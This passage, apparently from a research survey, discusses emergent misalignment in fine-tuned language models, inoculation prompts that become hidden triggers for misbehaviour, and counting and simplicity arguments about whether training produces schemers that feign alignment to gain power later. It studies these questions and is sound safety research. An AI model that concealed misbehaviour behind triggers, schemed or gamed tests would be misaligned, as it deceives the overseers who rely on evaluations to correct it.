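In the original experiment, GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone and gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. Replacing a tenth of the data with ordinary chat therefore hid nearly all of the misalignment from the standard test. Adding much more chat had little further effect on GPT-4o's answers with the coding prompt, and even models trained on data with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when given that prompt.

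Putting the question inside a code template also raised the rate of misaligned answers, as did mentioning that the user was a professional Python programmer, though by less. When the team trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture that included bad security advice, asking it to explain things to a complete beginner brought out the misalignment. Murray and colleagues found a less harmful version of this in Tülu 3, where uneven post-training data tied odd behaviors to particular formats.

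The averages hide irregular results for a few questions, including one that offers the model a wish. On these questions, the rate was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share increased further. The pattern held across six training runs, so the amount of bad data can't be the only factor.

Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. The team first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. This amounts to about three of the 800 answers sampled per model (100 for each of the eight questions). GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also continued to give misaligned answers with the coding prompt after such training, DeepSeek even after about 43,000 conversations.

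The backdoor in the largest *Sleeper Agents* models held up much better against later training that left out the trigger. The difference may be because the insecure-code training contained no ordinary answers, so the model had not learned a sharp boundary that could have protected the bad behaviour.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give the example of training data in which a model cheats on programming tests. The added instruction would tell the model to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler case in which every answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. An instruction to speak Spanish should let the model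 learn to use capitals by default without also learning to use Spanish by default.

This can work because the instruction already makes the unwanted answer more likely. Training then has less error to correct, so it tends to change the model's default behavior less. This resembles gradient starvation, with the instruction as the easy cue.

Inoculation prompting often works well on standard tests. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Africa and Holmes (2026) note in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic used the method in high-risk parts of training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

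But the instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Restoring this prompt brought the misalignment back, which is weak evidence of a trigger because the prompt describes a malicious assistant. However, the model also misbehaved when given a system prompt to be "maximally truth-seeking". The original GPT-4.1 did not, and neither did a version trained on secure code.

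They also retested the earlier control in which users requested insecure code for a security course. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. But when the question came with a similar classroom framing, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, even though the framing stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. GPT-4o's rate with the framing was only 0.3%.

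The strongest trigger came from a dataset that Betley and colleagues built for *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*. It contains 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." They asked the model its name in the distinctive format and counted how often it answered "Hitler".

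| System prompt during the test | Without inoculation | With inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten training runs |
| The exact inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the run |

The results for the exact prompt are good evidence that inoculation created a new trigger, as the same words had the opposite effect on models without inoculation. The "be funny" result is less clear because that prompt also raised the rate in models without inoculation. An instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases.

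A different inoculation prompt asked for an answer that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, and it left a much narrower trigger. Close paraphrases of it restored the persona, but looser variations did not. The range of prompts that restore the persona therefore depends on how the inoculation prompt is worded, and nobody can yet predict that range reliably.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found similar behaviour when a special token labelled the bad data. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still produced misaligned answers, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

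### Prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour

If inoculation works because the prompt describes the bad behaviour, an irrelevant prompt should not help. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) tested this in seven set-ups from earlier studies. The irrelevant prompts included a statement that honey never spoils and one telling the model it was a perfume designer called Elizabeth.

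Removing some of these prompts also suppressed the trained behaviour. Riché and Warncke call the underlying effect *conditionalization*. A trait is conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the model shows the trait much more strongly in prompts with that pattern than in a varied set of prompts without it. By this definition, an ordinary backdoor is an extreme case of conditionalization.

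The effect was strong in models trained to adopt a style of writing, and moderate in those trained on bad medical advice, insecure code, reward hacking and toxic replies. Results from a set-up with programming tests were inconclusive. In the Spanish-and-capitals set-up, irrelevant prompts unexpectedly made the traits generalize better, so a fixed prompt doesn't always confine what a model learns.

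Even switching from one neutral system prompt in training to another in testing could lower the measured rate of emergent misalignment. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come simply from testing the model on prompts unlike those it was trained on. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) supports this by showing that harmful data with the same meaning caused much more misalignment when its format was closer to that of the test questions.

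A fixed prompt can also make traits the developer wants to keep appear less often when the prompt is absent. In one case, the training answers were French and playful, and the inoculation prompt asked only for playfulness. Without the prompt, the model showed less of both. Riché and Warncke then used thousands of rephrasings of the prompt, so that no single string appeared in every example. This restored most of the French and increased the playfulness only slightly.

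Rephrasing the inoculation prompt weakened its effect much more in the misalignment set-ups. It removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment when the training data showed reward hacking, and all of it when the data was insecure code. A developer who varies the prompt to avoid creating a narrow trigger may therefore lose the benefit of inoculation.

These experiments used fairly small models and one training run per condition, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Riché and Warncke don't claim that conditionalization explains everything. They think that when inoculation works well, it's mainly because it acts more strongly on the unwanted trait than on the other traits.

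### Does a model need good examples for contrast?

In the recipe and code mixtures, good examples appeared alongside bad ones, and the cue told them apart. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) removed the good examples to test whether this contrast had taught the model to use the cue.

He trained three models only on harmful medical advice, and every request ended with an instruction to answer between start and end tags. "Always be harmful" and "be harmful when the prompt asks for tags" fit this data equally well, so the tags are a chosen cue, meaning one the data doesn't require the model to use. They would be a forced cue if the data also included good examples without the tags.

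| Model | Misaligned answers without the tag instruction | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

When Saxena trained on the harmful advice without any tag instruction, the rates were 9.5% to 23.5%, so the instruction confined the misalignment without much reducing it. Adding good medical examples made little difference, with rates of 0.2–0.5% without the instruction and 11.8–21.8% with it. Confining the misalignment therefore does not require contrast in the fine-tuning data.

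It may still matter earlier in a model's training. All three models had already had instruction training, so they started with a harmless default and a strong tendency to let instructions shape their answers. Changing how they respond to one unusual instruction may be easier than changing that default. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that habits stay more closely tied to prompts that move a model's activations further from their usual state.

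The containment was also incomplete with risky financial advice, where the models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the instruction. Saxena suggests that financial ideas are too common in general knowledge for the model to isolate them. These answers and the mixed results for irrelevant prompts make "fundamental property" seem too strong.

Saxena also argues that the models responded to the meaning of the trigger rather than its wording. Qwen's rate was 21.8% with the original tag instruction and still 10% to 11% when the instruction was rephrased. In another test, he trained Qwen to begin its answers with "it looks like a duck". The rate was 17.5% with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck". These results rule out dependence on an exact string, but they don't separate meaning from wording, because the duck phrases share most of their words and the rephrased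 instructions still mention both tags. The inoculation results, where prompts of opposite meaning sometimes worked, suggest that meaning isn't the whole explanation.

A model can learn a trigger without contrasting examples, but such examples can make the trigger narrower. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) attribute unwanted triggers to inoculation data that never shows where the bad behaviour should stop. They took a small set of clean examples with varied prompts, including negations of the inoculation prompt. The set equalled 5% of the training data, and they repeated it until it filled a quarter of the training positions. On average across five set-ups, prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait then produced it no more often than in models trained only on clean data, but the exact inoculation prompt still triggered it.

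### Similar states, different words

The model's internal state may identify triggers more reliably than a prompt's wording or meaning. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They then tested a wide range of other system prompts and measured how often each brought misalignment back.

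For each prompt t, they computed

a(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ).

Here h(q, t) is the model's internal state just before it answers question q, and μ is the average of these states over the inoculated training examples. The cosine is close to 1 when two states point in nearly the same direction. For comparison, the team used a separate language model to measure how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. They also ran a harmless version of the experiment, in which inoculation suppressed a habit of answering in capitals.

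| Behaviour | Model size | Correlation with internal similarity | Correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

These are rank correlations, so 1 would mean that the measure put the prompts in the right order. Text similarity probably failed for capitals because some test prompts forbade capitals in much the same words as the inoculation prompt, and other, announcement-style prompts suggested capitals without mentioning them.

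The comparison somewhat favours the internal measure, because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where it correlated best. They also did not alter the internal states to see whether the behaviour changed, so the similarity may accompany the misalignment without causing it. Still, the result fits with how *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes a backdoor, as a region of internal feature space. The result could help developers choose which prompts to test, provided they already know which training examples were suspect.

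### How much carries over to real training

Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up a toy setting. They used small-scale fine-tuning, usually on another model's answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own. To get closer to reinforcement learning, they had models give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained each model on either its own answers or another model's. This table gives the rates of misaligned answers when they restored the exact inoculation prompt.

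| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, longer prompt | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, longer prompt | 16.1% | 15.1% |

GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers also stopped reacting to prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt. In the version with insecure code for a class, training on its own code cut its rate with the classroom framing from 8.0% to 0%. Qwen3-32B benefited little in the trivia test above, but when the team filtered the answers more strictly, its rate was 2.3% after training on its own answers and 11.5% after training on GPT-4.1's.

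A further experiment ranked answers by how unlikely the model being trained was to give them. As the answers became less likely, DeepSeek's rate with the inoculation prompt rose from 0.2% to a peak of 8.7%. This is probably because a model learns little from its own answers under the prompt. If so, some of the benefit comes from weaker training overall, not from better separation of good and bad behaviour. Training GPT-4.1 on its own insecure code without inoculation also cut its misalignment on ordinary questions from 57.7% to 28.7%.

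Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. When the answers explained why the user wanted a wrong answer, DeepSeek's rate with the exact prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in the earlier experiment. The rate was 6.3% when the team removed the reasoning from the same answers, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. That study tested the models only without the inoculation prompt, so it couldn't show whether the prompt had become a trigger. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated on nearly every task with their training prompt and almost never without it. This shows that cheating can become tied to a prompt, but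 it doesn't show that broad misalignment can.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also observed conditional misalignment without inoculation. Safety training on chats eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent. Their training set-up was much more realistic than the recipes, so this result is perhaps the best reason to take the problem seriously in real systems.

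Several fixes look promising once a developer knows the trigger. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained inoculated models to respond when the inoculation prompt is present as they would without it. With the prompt present, misalignment then fell to nearly zero in three models, and paraphrases of the prompt also lost most of their effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaced the prompt with a small, removable set of weights, and this greatly weakened the unexpected triggers.

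Africa and Holmes instead used a new token as the inoculation prompt and deleted it before release so that users could not type it. When a Qwen model was trained on dangerous sports advice with a version of ordinary inoculation, prompts describing the bad behaviour in English produced misaligned answers 32% of the time. With the deleted token, the rate was 0.1%. The method failed for flattery and harassment. An automated search with access to the weights also found prompts that partly restored the bad advice in two of the three models tested. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour but does not remove it.

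## What simplicity arguments predict about learned goals

The mouse that ran to the corner had learned one of several goals consistent with its training. AI safety researchers have tried to predict which goal a much more capable model would learn when several are consistent with its training. Many of their arguments rely on some idea of simplicity, and most of these predict that the model would learn an unintended goal.

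### Proxies that save work

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider models that plan, meaning that they search for actions that score well on some internal objective. Training selects such a model for its actions, without inspecting the objective. One argument for expecting a proxy objective concerns computation:

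1. A model with the intended goal has to work out, while it is running, which things around it serve that goal.
2. A model that values a good proxy can skip this step, because training has already found the proxy.
3. As long as the proxy reliably goes with the intended goal, the model can spend the saved effort on better plans.
4. Training may therefore favour the proxy.

They use human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people care about food, pain and company. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later.

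Another argument concerns the length of the model's description:

1. Many proxies earn as much reward in training as the intended goal does.
2. With so many to choose from, some proxy probably has a shorter description than the intended goal.
3. Training favours models with shorter descriptions.
4. Training will therefore usually produce a model with a proxy goal.

The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from classifiers choosing between cues, not from agents choosing between goals.

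Richer training data doesn't always help an agent learn the intended goal. Suppose an agent is rewarded for light, and the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button and wait ten seconds. The agent might come to value pressing the button. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button press, but an agent that values light and one that values button presses behave identically, so the reward can't distinguish between them.

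### Counting schemers

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a more worrying outcome, in which a model performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith calls such a model a *schemer*. Researchers have used planted backdoors to study this kind of deceptive alignment. A schemer's goal need not resemble the reward at all, unlike the mouse's goal, which had to match the reward in its training mazes.

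Carlsmith gives a *counting argument* for expecting schemers. Suppose a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins within an episode, roughly one run of the task.

1. To earn high reward, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting gold coins, getting something that nearly always goes with them, or getting the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, provided that doing well in training is a good way to gain the power to pursue it.
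3. Among models that earn high reward, there are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict version and puts little weight on it, because the last step treats every model as equally likely. He compares it to guessing that Bob had dinner at a Chinese restaurant because his town has ten of them for every Mexican one, even though Bob may prefer Mexican food.

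Training can easily overcome even an enormous ratio of schemer goals to non-schemer goals. Suppose the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and each training step can halve the remaining possibilities. A hundred extra steps would then be enough to reach a non-schemer, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But this only works if something in training favors non-schemers.

Carlsmith is persuaded by the version he calls hazy. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to expect something else. He admits that this argument is informal. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained with the standard methods of the time.

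Carlsmith also considers an argument from simplicity:

1. Training favours models with simpler goals.
2. Almost any long-term goal can motivate a schemer, so some schemer goals are very simple.
3. The goals of non-schemers have to fit the task, which makes them more complex.
4. Training therefore favours schemers.

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals but thinks the advantage may be tiny. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world, whatever its goal is, so the goal only has to point to one of them. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At roughly one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal saves about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

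Scheming also requires extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out from its long-term goal that it should do well in training, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to act. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

### The same count for memorization

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of functions that fit the training problems is therefore

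19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. If training were equally likely to find any of them, the network would practically never learn to add, but networks do learn this.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on other data. These networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy but did little better than chance on a two-class test. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network with 98.5% test accuracy.

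Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible goals gives no information about what training will produce. They also doubt that a model has a separate goal to count. On their view, a model learns many context-dependent habits, and a "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. This resembles the sceptical reading of the maze agents, on which they have a misplaced detector.

### Counts and weights

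The disagreement is clearer if the number of possible models and the chance of finding each one are separate quantities. Let N_s and N_n be the numbers of schemers and non-schemers that fit the training data, and let p_s and p_n be the average probabilities that training produces any particular one of them. The odds of getting a schemer are then

(N_s · p_s) / (N_n · p_n).

Suppose there are a million possible schemers for every non-schemer, but training is only a ten-millionth as likely to produce any given schemer as any given non-schemer. The odds are then ten to one against getting a schemer. Counting gives only the number of schemers and non-schemers, N_s and N_n. The strict counting argument also assumes that training is as likely to produce any given schemer as any given non-schemer, so that p_s equals p_n.

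Readers of the essay, including Hubinger, answered that the proper count is of parameter settings, or programs, instead of functions, and that this count gives the right result for memorization too. A simple function leaves more of the program free to vary, so more programs compute it. For example, if programs are 100 bits long, a general rule that needs 20 bits leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ programs compute it. A function that memorizes the training data and needs 90 bits leaves only 10 free. Even if there are 2⁶⁰ such functions, they account for only 2⁷⁰ programs, so programs for the general rule are about a thousand times as common.

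This is a good answer to the claim that every counting argument predicts memorization. But it turns counting into weighting by simplicity, so the argument for schemers requires an estimate of how many parameter settings produce them, which nobody has.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) counts all the predictors that fit a finite sample, but adds that a model generalizes correctly if its inductive bias matches the structure of the world. This count therefore also has to weight each predictor by how strongly the inductive bias favors it.

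The success of neural networks at addition is also limited as evidence about goals because the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. A schemer would pass that kind of test as easily as the blue-strip rule does.

CoinRun is more relevant because the agent had to choose between goals. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader pointed out that moving the coin in a few levels improved the agents' behaviour, even though countless strange goals must also have fitted those levels. This suggests that training strongly favours some goals over others. Another reader replied that a schemer would also collect the coin in those levels, whatever its real goal was. The CoinRun agents were far too simple to scheme, so their improvement is evidence only about ordinary proxies.

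Belrose and Pope also argue that what we know about training counts against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Networks with planted backdoors do learn such abrupt changes, but usually because the labels require them. Nothing in the training data would require a schemer's change of behaviour, so the argument has some force. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith estimated 25% on the assumption that training has already produced a model that pursues goals, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

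### What makes a goal simple?

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that explaining good generalization by a bias towards simple models also requires explaining why simplicity is a good guide in the problem at hand. For predictions, the reason may be that real patterns tend to be simple. Carlsmith notes that this explanation doesn't carry over to goals because, unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no "true goal" in the world for a simple guess to match. A bias that helps a model predict well could therefore give it the wrong goal.

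The word "simple" has several meanings in these arguments. A goal might be simple because a short program can specify it, because a model can check with little computation whether something serves it, or because a pretrained model already represents it. Program length also depends on the programming language. Carlsmith warns against using "simpler" to mean just "more probable", since that assumes what the argument should prove.

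A made-up example shows how much the choice of meaning matters. Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model to tidy mailboxes and rewards it for archiving messages the user doesn't need. In the training mailboxes, every unneeded message is a newsletter or automatic notice, comes from one of 3,000 addresses, and closely repeats an earlier message. Three goals then earn the same reward.

| Goal: archive messages that… | Program written from scratch | Work for each message | Change to the pretrained model |
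|---|---|---|---|
| the user doesn't need (intended) | Very long | Moderate | Small |
| closely repeat another message | Short | Large, since it compares each message with all the others | Moderate |
| come from the 3,000 addresses | Long | Very small | Large, since the model has to store the list |

A preference for short programs favours the goal about repeated messages, and a preference for less computation favours the address list. A preference for concepts the model already has favours the intended goal, because a language model has learned a good concept of what people need from the letters and advertisements in its training data. The goals lead to different behaviour when a tax office sends a reminder in the same words as last year's. A model that archives repeated messages will hide the reminder from the user, who needs to see it.

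A small game agent starts with random weights, so it has no existing concepts to draw on, and only program length and computation could apply as measures of simplicity. For language models, the results from training on old bird names suggest that existing concepts matter most. Training on bad advice strengthens a harmful persona, which suggests that these concepts needn't be benign.

Pressure to use less computation can also make schemers less likely, because they need extra reasoning, and misaligned proxy goals more likely, because they require less. Hubinger and colleagues therefore call a penalty on computing time a "double-edged sword". It might make learned planners less likely, but any that still arose would be more likely to have proxy goals.

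The preferred rule can also change with the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) measures simplicity by the total number of bits needed to describe both a model and the data given the model:

L(model) + L(data | model).

Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and makes no mistakes, while a shortcut takes 100 bits but is wrong on 1% of examples. Recording where the shortcut fails takes about 0.08 bits per example. The shortcut and the record of its errors together take fewer bits than the intended rule up to about 11,000 examples, and more beyond that. If the shortcut never fails in training, it remains the shorter description however much data there is.

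### Alice and Bob

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may produce a misgeneralizing agent if the training environment is ambiguous between two goals. The theorem doesn't identify which goal the agent will learn. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied this choice by building the alternatives into a model.

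They describe the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies. Given a prompt x, it produces the answer y with probability

π_w(y|x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y|x), where w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j).

Here π_i is one policy, w_i is its weight, and η_i is the adjustable number that determines the weight. Let r_i be the policy's average reward in training and R̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the η_i to increase the reward, changes them at the rate

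dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄).

Let r* be the highest reward that any of the policies earns. Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results for cases where the rewards are not all equal:

- if r_i < r*, then w_i → 0;
- if r_i = r_j = r* and w_i starts out larger than w_j, then the ratio w_i/w_j keeps growing.

Reward eliminates inferior policies. Among equally good policies, an initial lead grows because the rate of change includes w_i, so training more strongly reinforces a policy that the model already follows more often.

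For example, suppose three policies start with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, and that the first two earn a reward of 1 while the third earns 0. According to the equations, when the third has fallen to 1%, the first has about 85% and the second about 14%. The ratio of the first to the second has grown from 2:1 to about 6:1, although both earn the same reward.

The growth depends on the training algorithm. Under *natural* gradient ascent, which corrects for how strongly each η_i affects the mixture, the ratio between equally good policies stays constant, so the policy that started ahead still ends ahead.

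In their main experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice questions. Each question was labelled "A" or "B", but the questions were otherwise the same. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

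The team then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to 0% on those labelled B. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. In a version with a 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the rewarded label and fell from 44% to 0% on the other.

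The effect also appeared in a version without named characters, where the model reasoned in English when following one policy and in Chinese when following the other. Rewarding correct answers to questions labelled B made it reason in Chinese about both A and B questions, and its accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%.

Alice earns more than Bob on questions labelled A, so this experiment shows reward eliminating an inferior policy. In another experiment from the study, two policies earn the same reward. The team first trained the model on examples of three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. These policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples, respectively. The team then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, which the 2024 policy refuses and the other two answer equally well. Afterwards, the model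 followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time.

Training rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, and the 2025 policy, which started ahead, prevailed. This is weak evidence that its lead grew, because a constant ratio of 15 to 5 would already give it 75%. When the team later rewarded answers for 2026, the model switched to the 2026 policy, but it never answered a question labelled 2027.

In the mathematical model, a prior bias decides the final outcome only among policies that earn equal reward. A policy that earns less reward disappears, however large its initial weight. In a training run of limited length, the bias can matter more, because a good policy's weight grows very slowly if it starts out tiny.

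The researchers wrote the policies and set their initial weights by choosing how often each appeared, so these experiments can't show whether a pretrained model would contain an Alice or a schemer, or whether simpler goals would start with larger weights. The proofs also assume that training only reweights the policies, whereas ordinary training can change them or create new ones.

### Predictions that could fail

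In the shortcut view of goals, a learned goal is a cue that training selects. Reward removes the goals that do worse in training, and the training method's bias selects among the rest. This view makes several testable predictions.

1. *Making a proxy easier to detect should make agents more likely to pursue it.* Researchers would have to measure ease of detection in separate networks, before training the agents. If the measurements didn't predict which of two equally rewarded goals the agents pursued, the view would lose its main support. Brown and Young have made successful predictions of this kind, but only within one family of mazes.

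2. *Random seeds should matter most when two cues are about equally easy to detect.* With one cue much easier than the other, nearly all agents should choose the same goal. The prediction fails if agents disagree just as often in both cases.

3. *More training data should help only if it includes cases that separate the goals.* Ten times as many levels with the coin at the far right should leave the agent running past a moved coin. If the extra levels alone taught it to seek the coin, something other than reward and a fixed bias would be at work.

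4. *An easier proxy should take more distinguishing examples to remove.* A test would vary how visible the proxy is and find the share of distinguishing levels at which agents learn the intended goal. That share should rise with the proxy's visibility.

5. *Teaching a model a concept beforehand should make related goals more likely.* Researchers could teach one copy of a model to recognize ripe fruit and another to recognize crate colours, without rewarding either for acting on what it recognizes. Both would then get the same ambiguous training as the packing robot. If the copies chose the same goal equally often, existing concepts would matter less than the bird-name results suggest.

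6. *Agents should tend to pursue a proxy before the intended goal.* Hubinger and colleagues expect this because pursuing the intended goal can require a model to learn how the proxy relates to it, as well as how to obtain the proxy. Tests on distinguishing levels throughout training would count against this if agents usually learned both goals together or the intended one first.

7. *A learned goal should involve something that went with reward in training.* Carlsmith observes that a strong enough preference for simple goals could instead produce a schemer that wants to maximize hydrogen, even if training was all about gold coins. He doubts that this would happen. An agent that competently pursued something unrelated to its past rewards would be evidence against the shortcut view, and it would make the arguments about schemers harder to dismiss.
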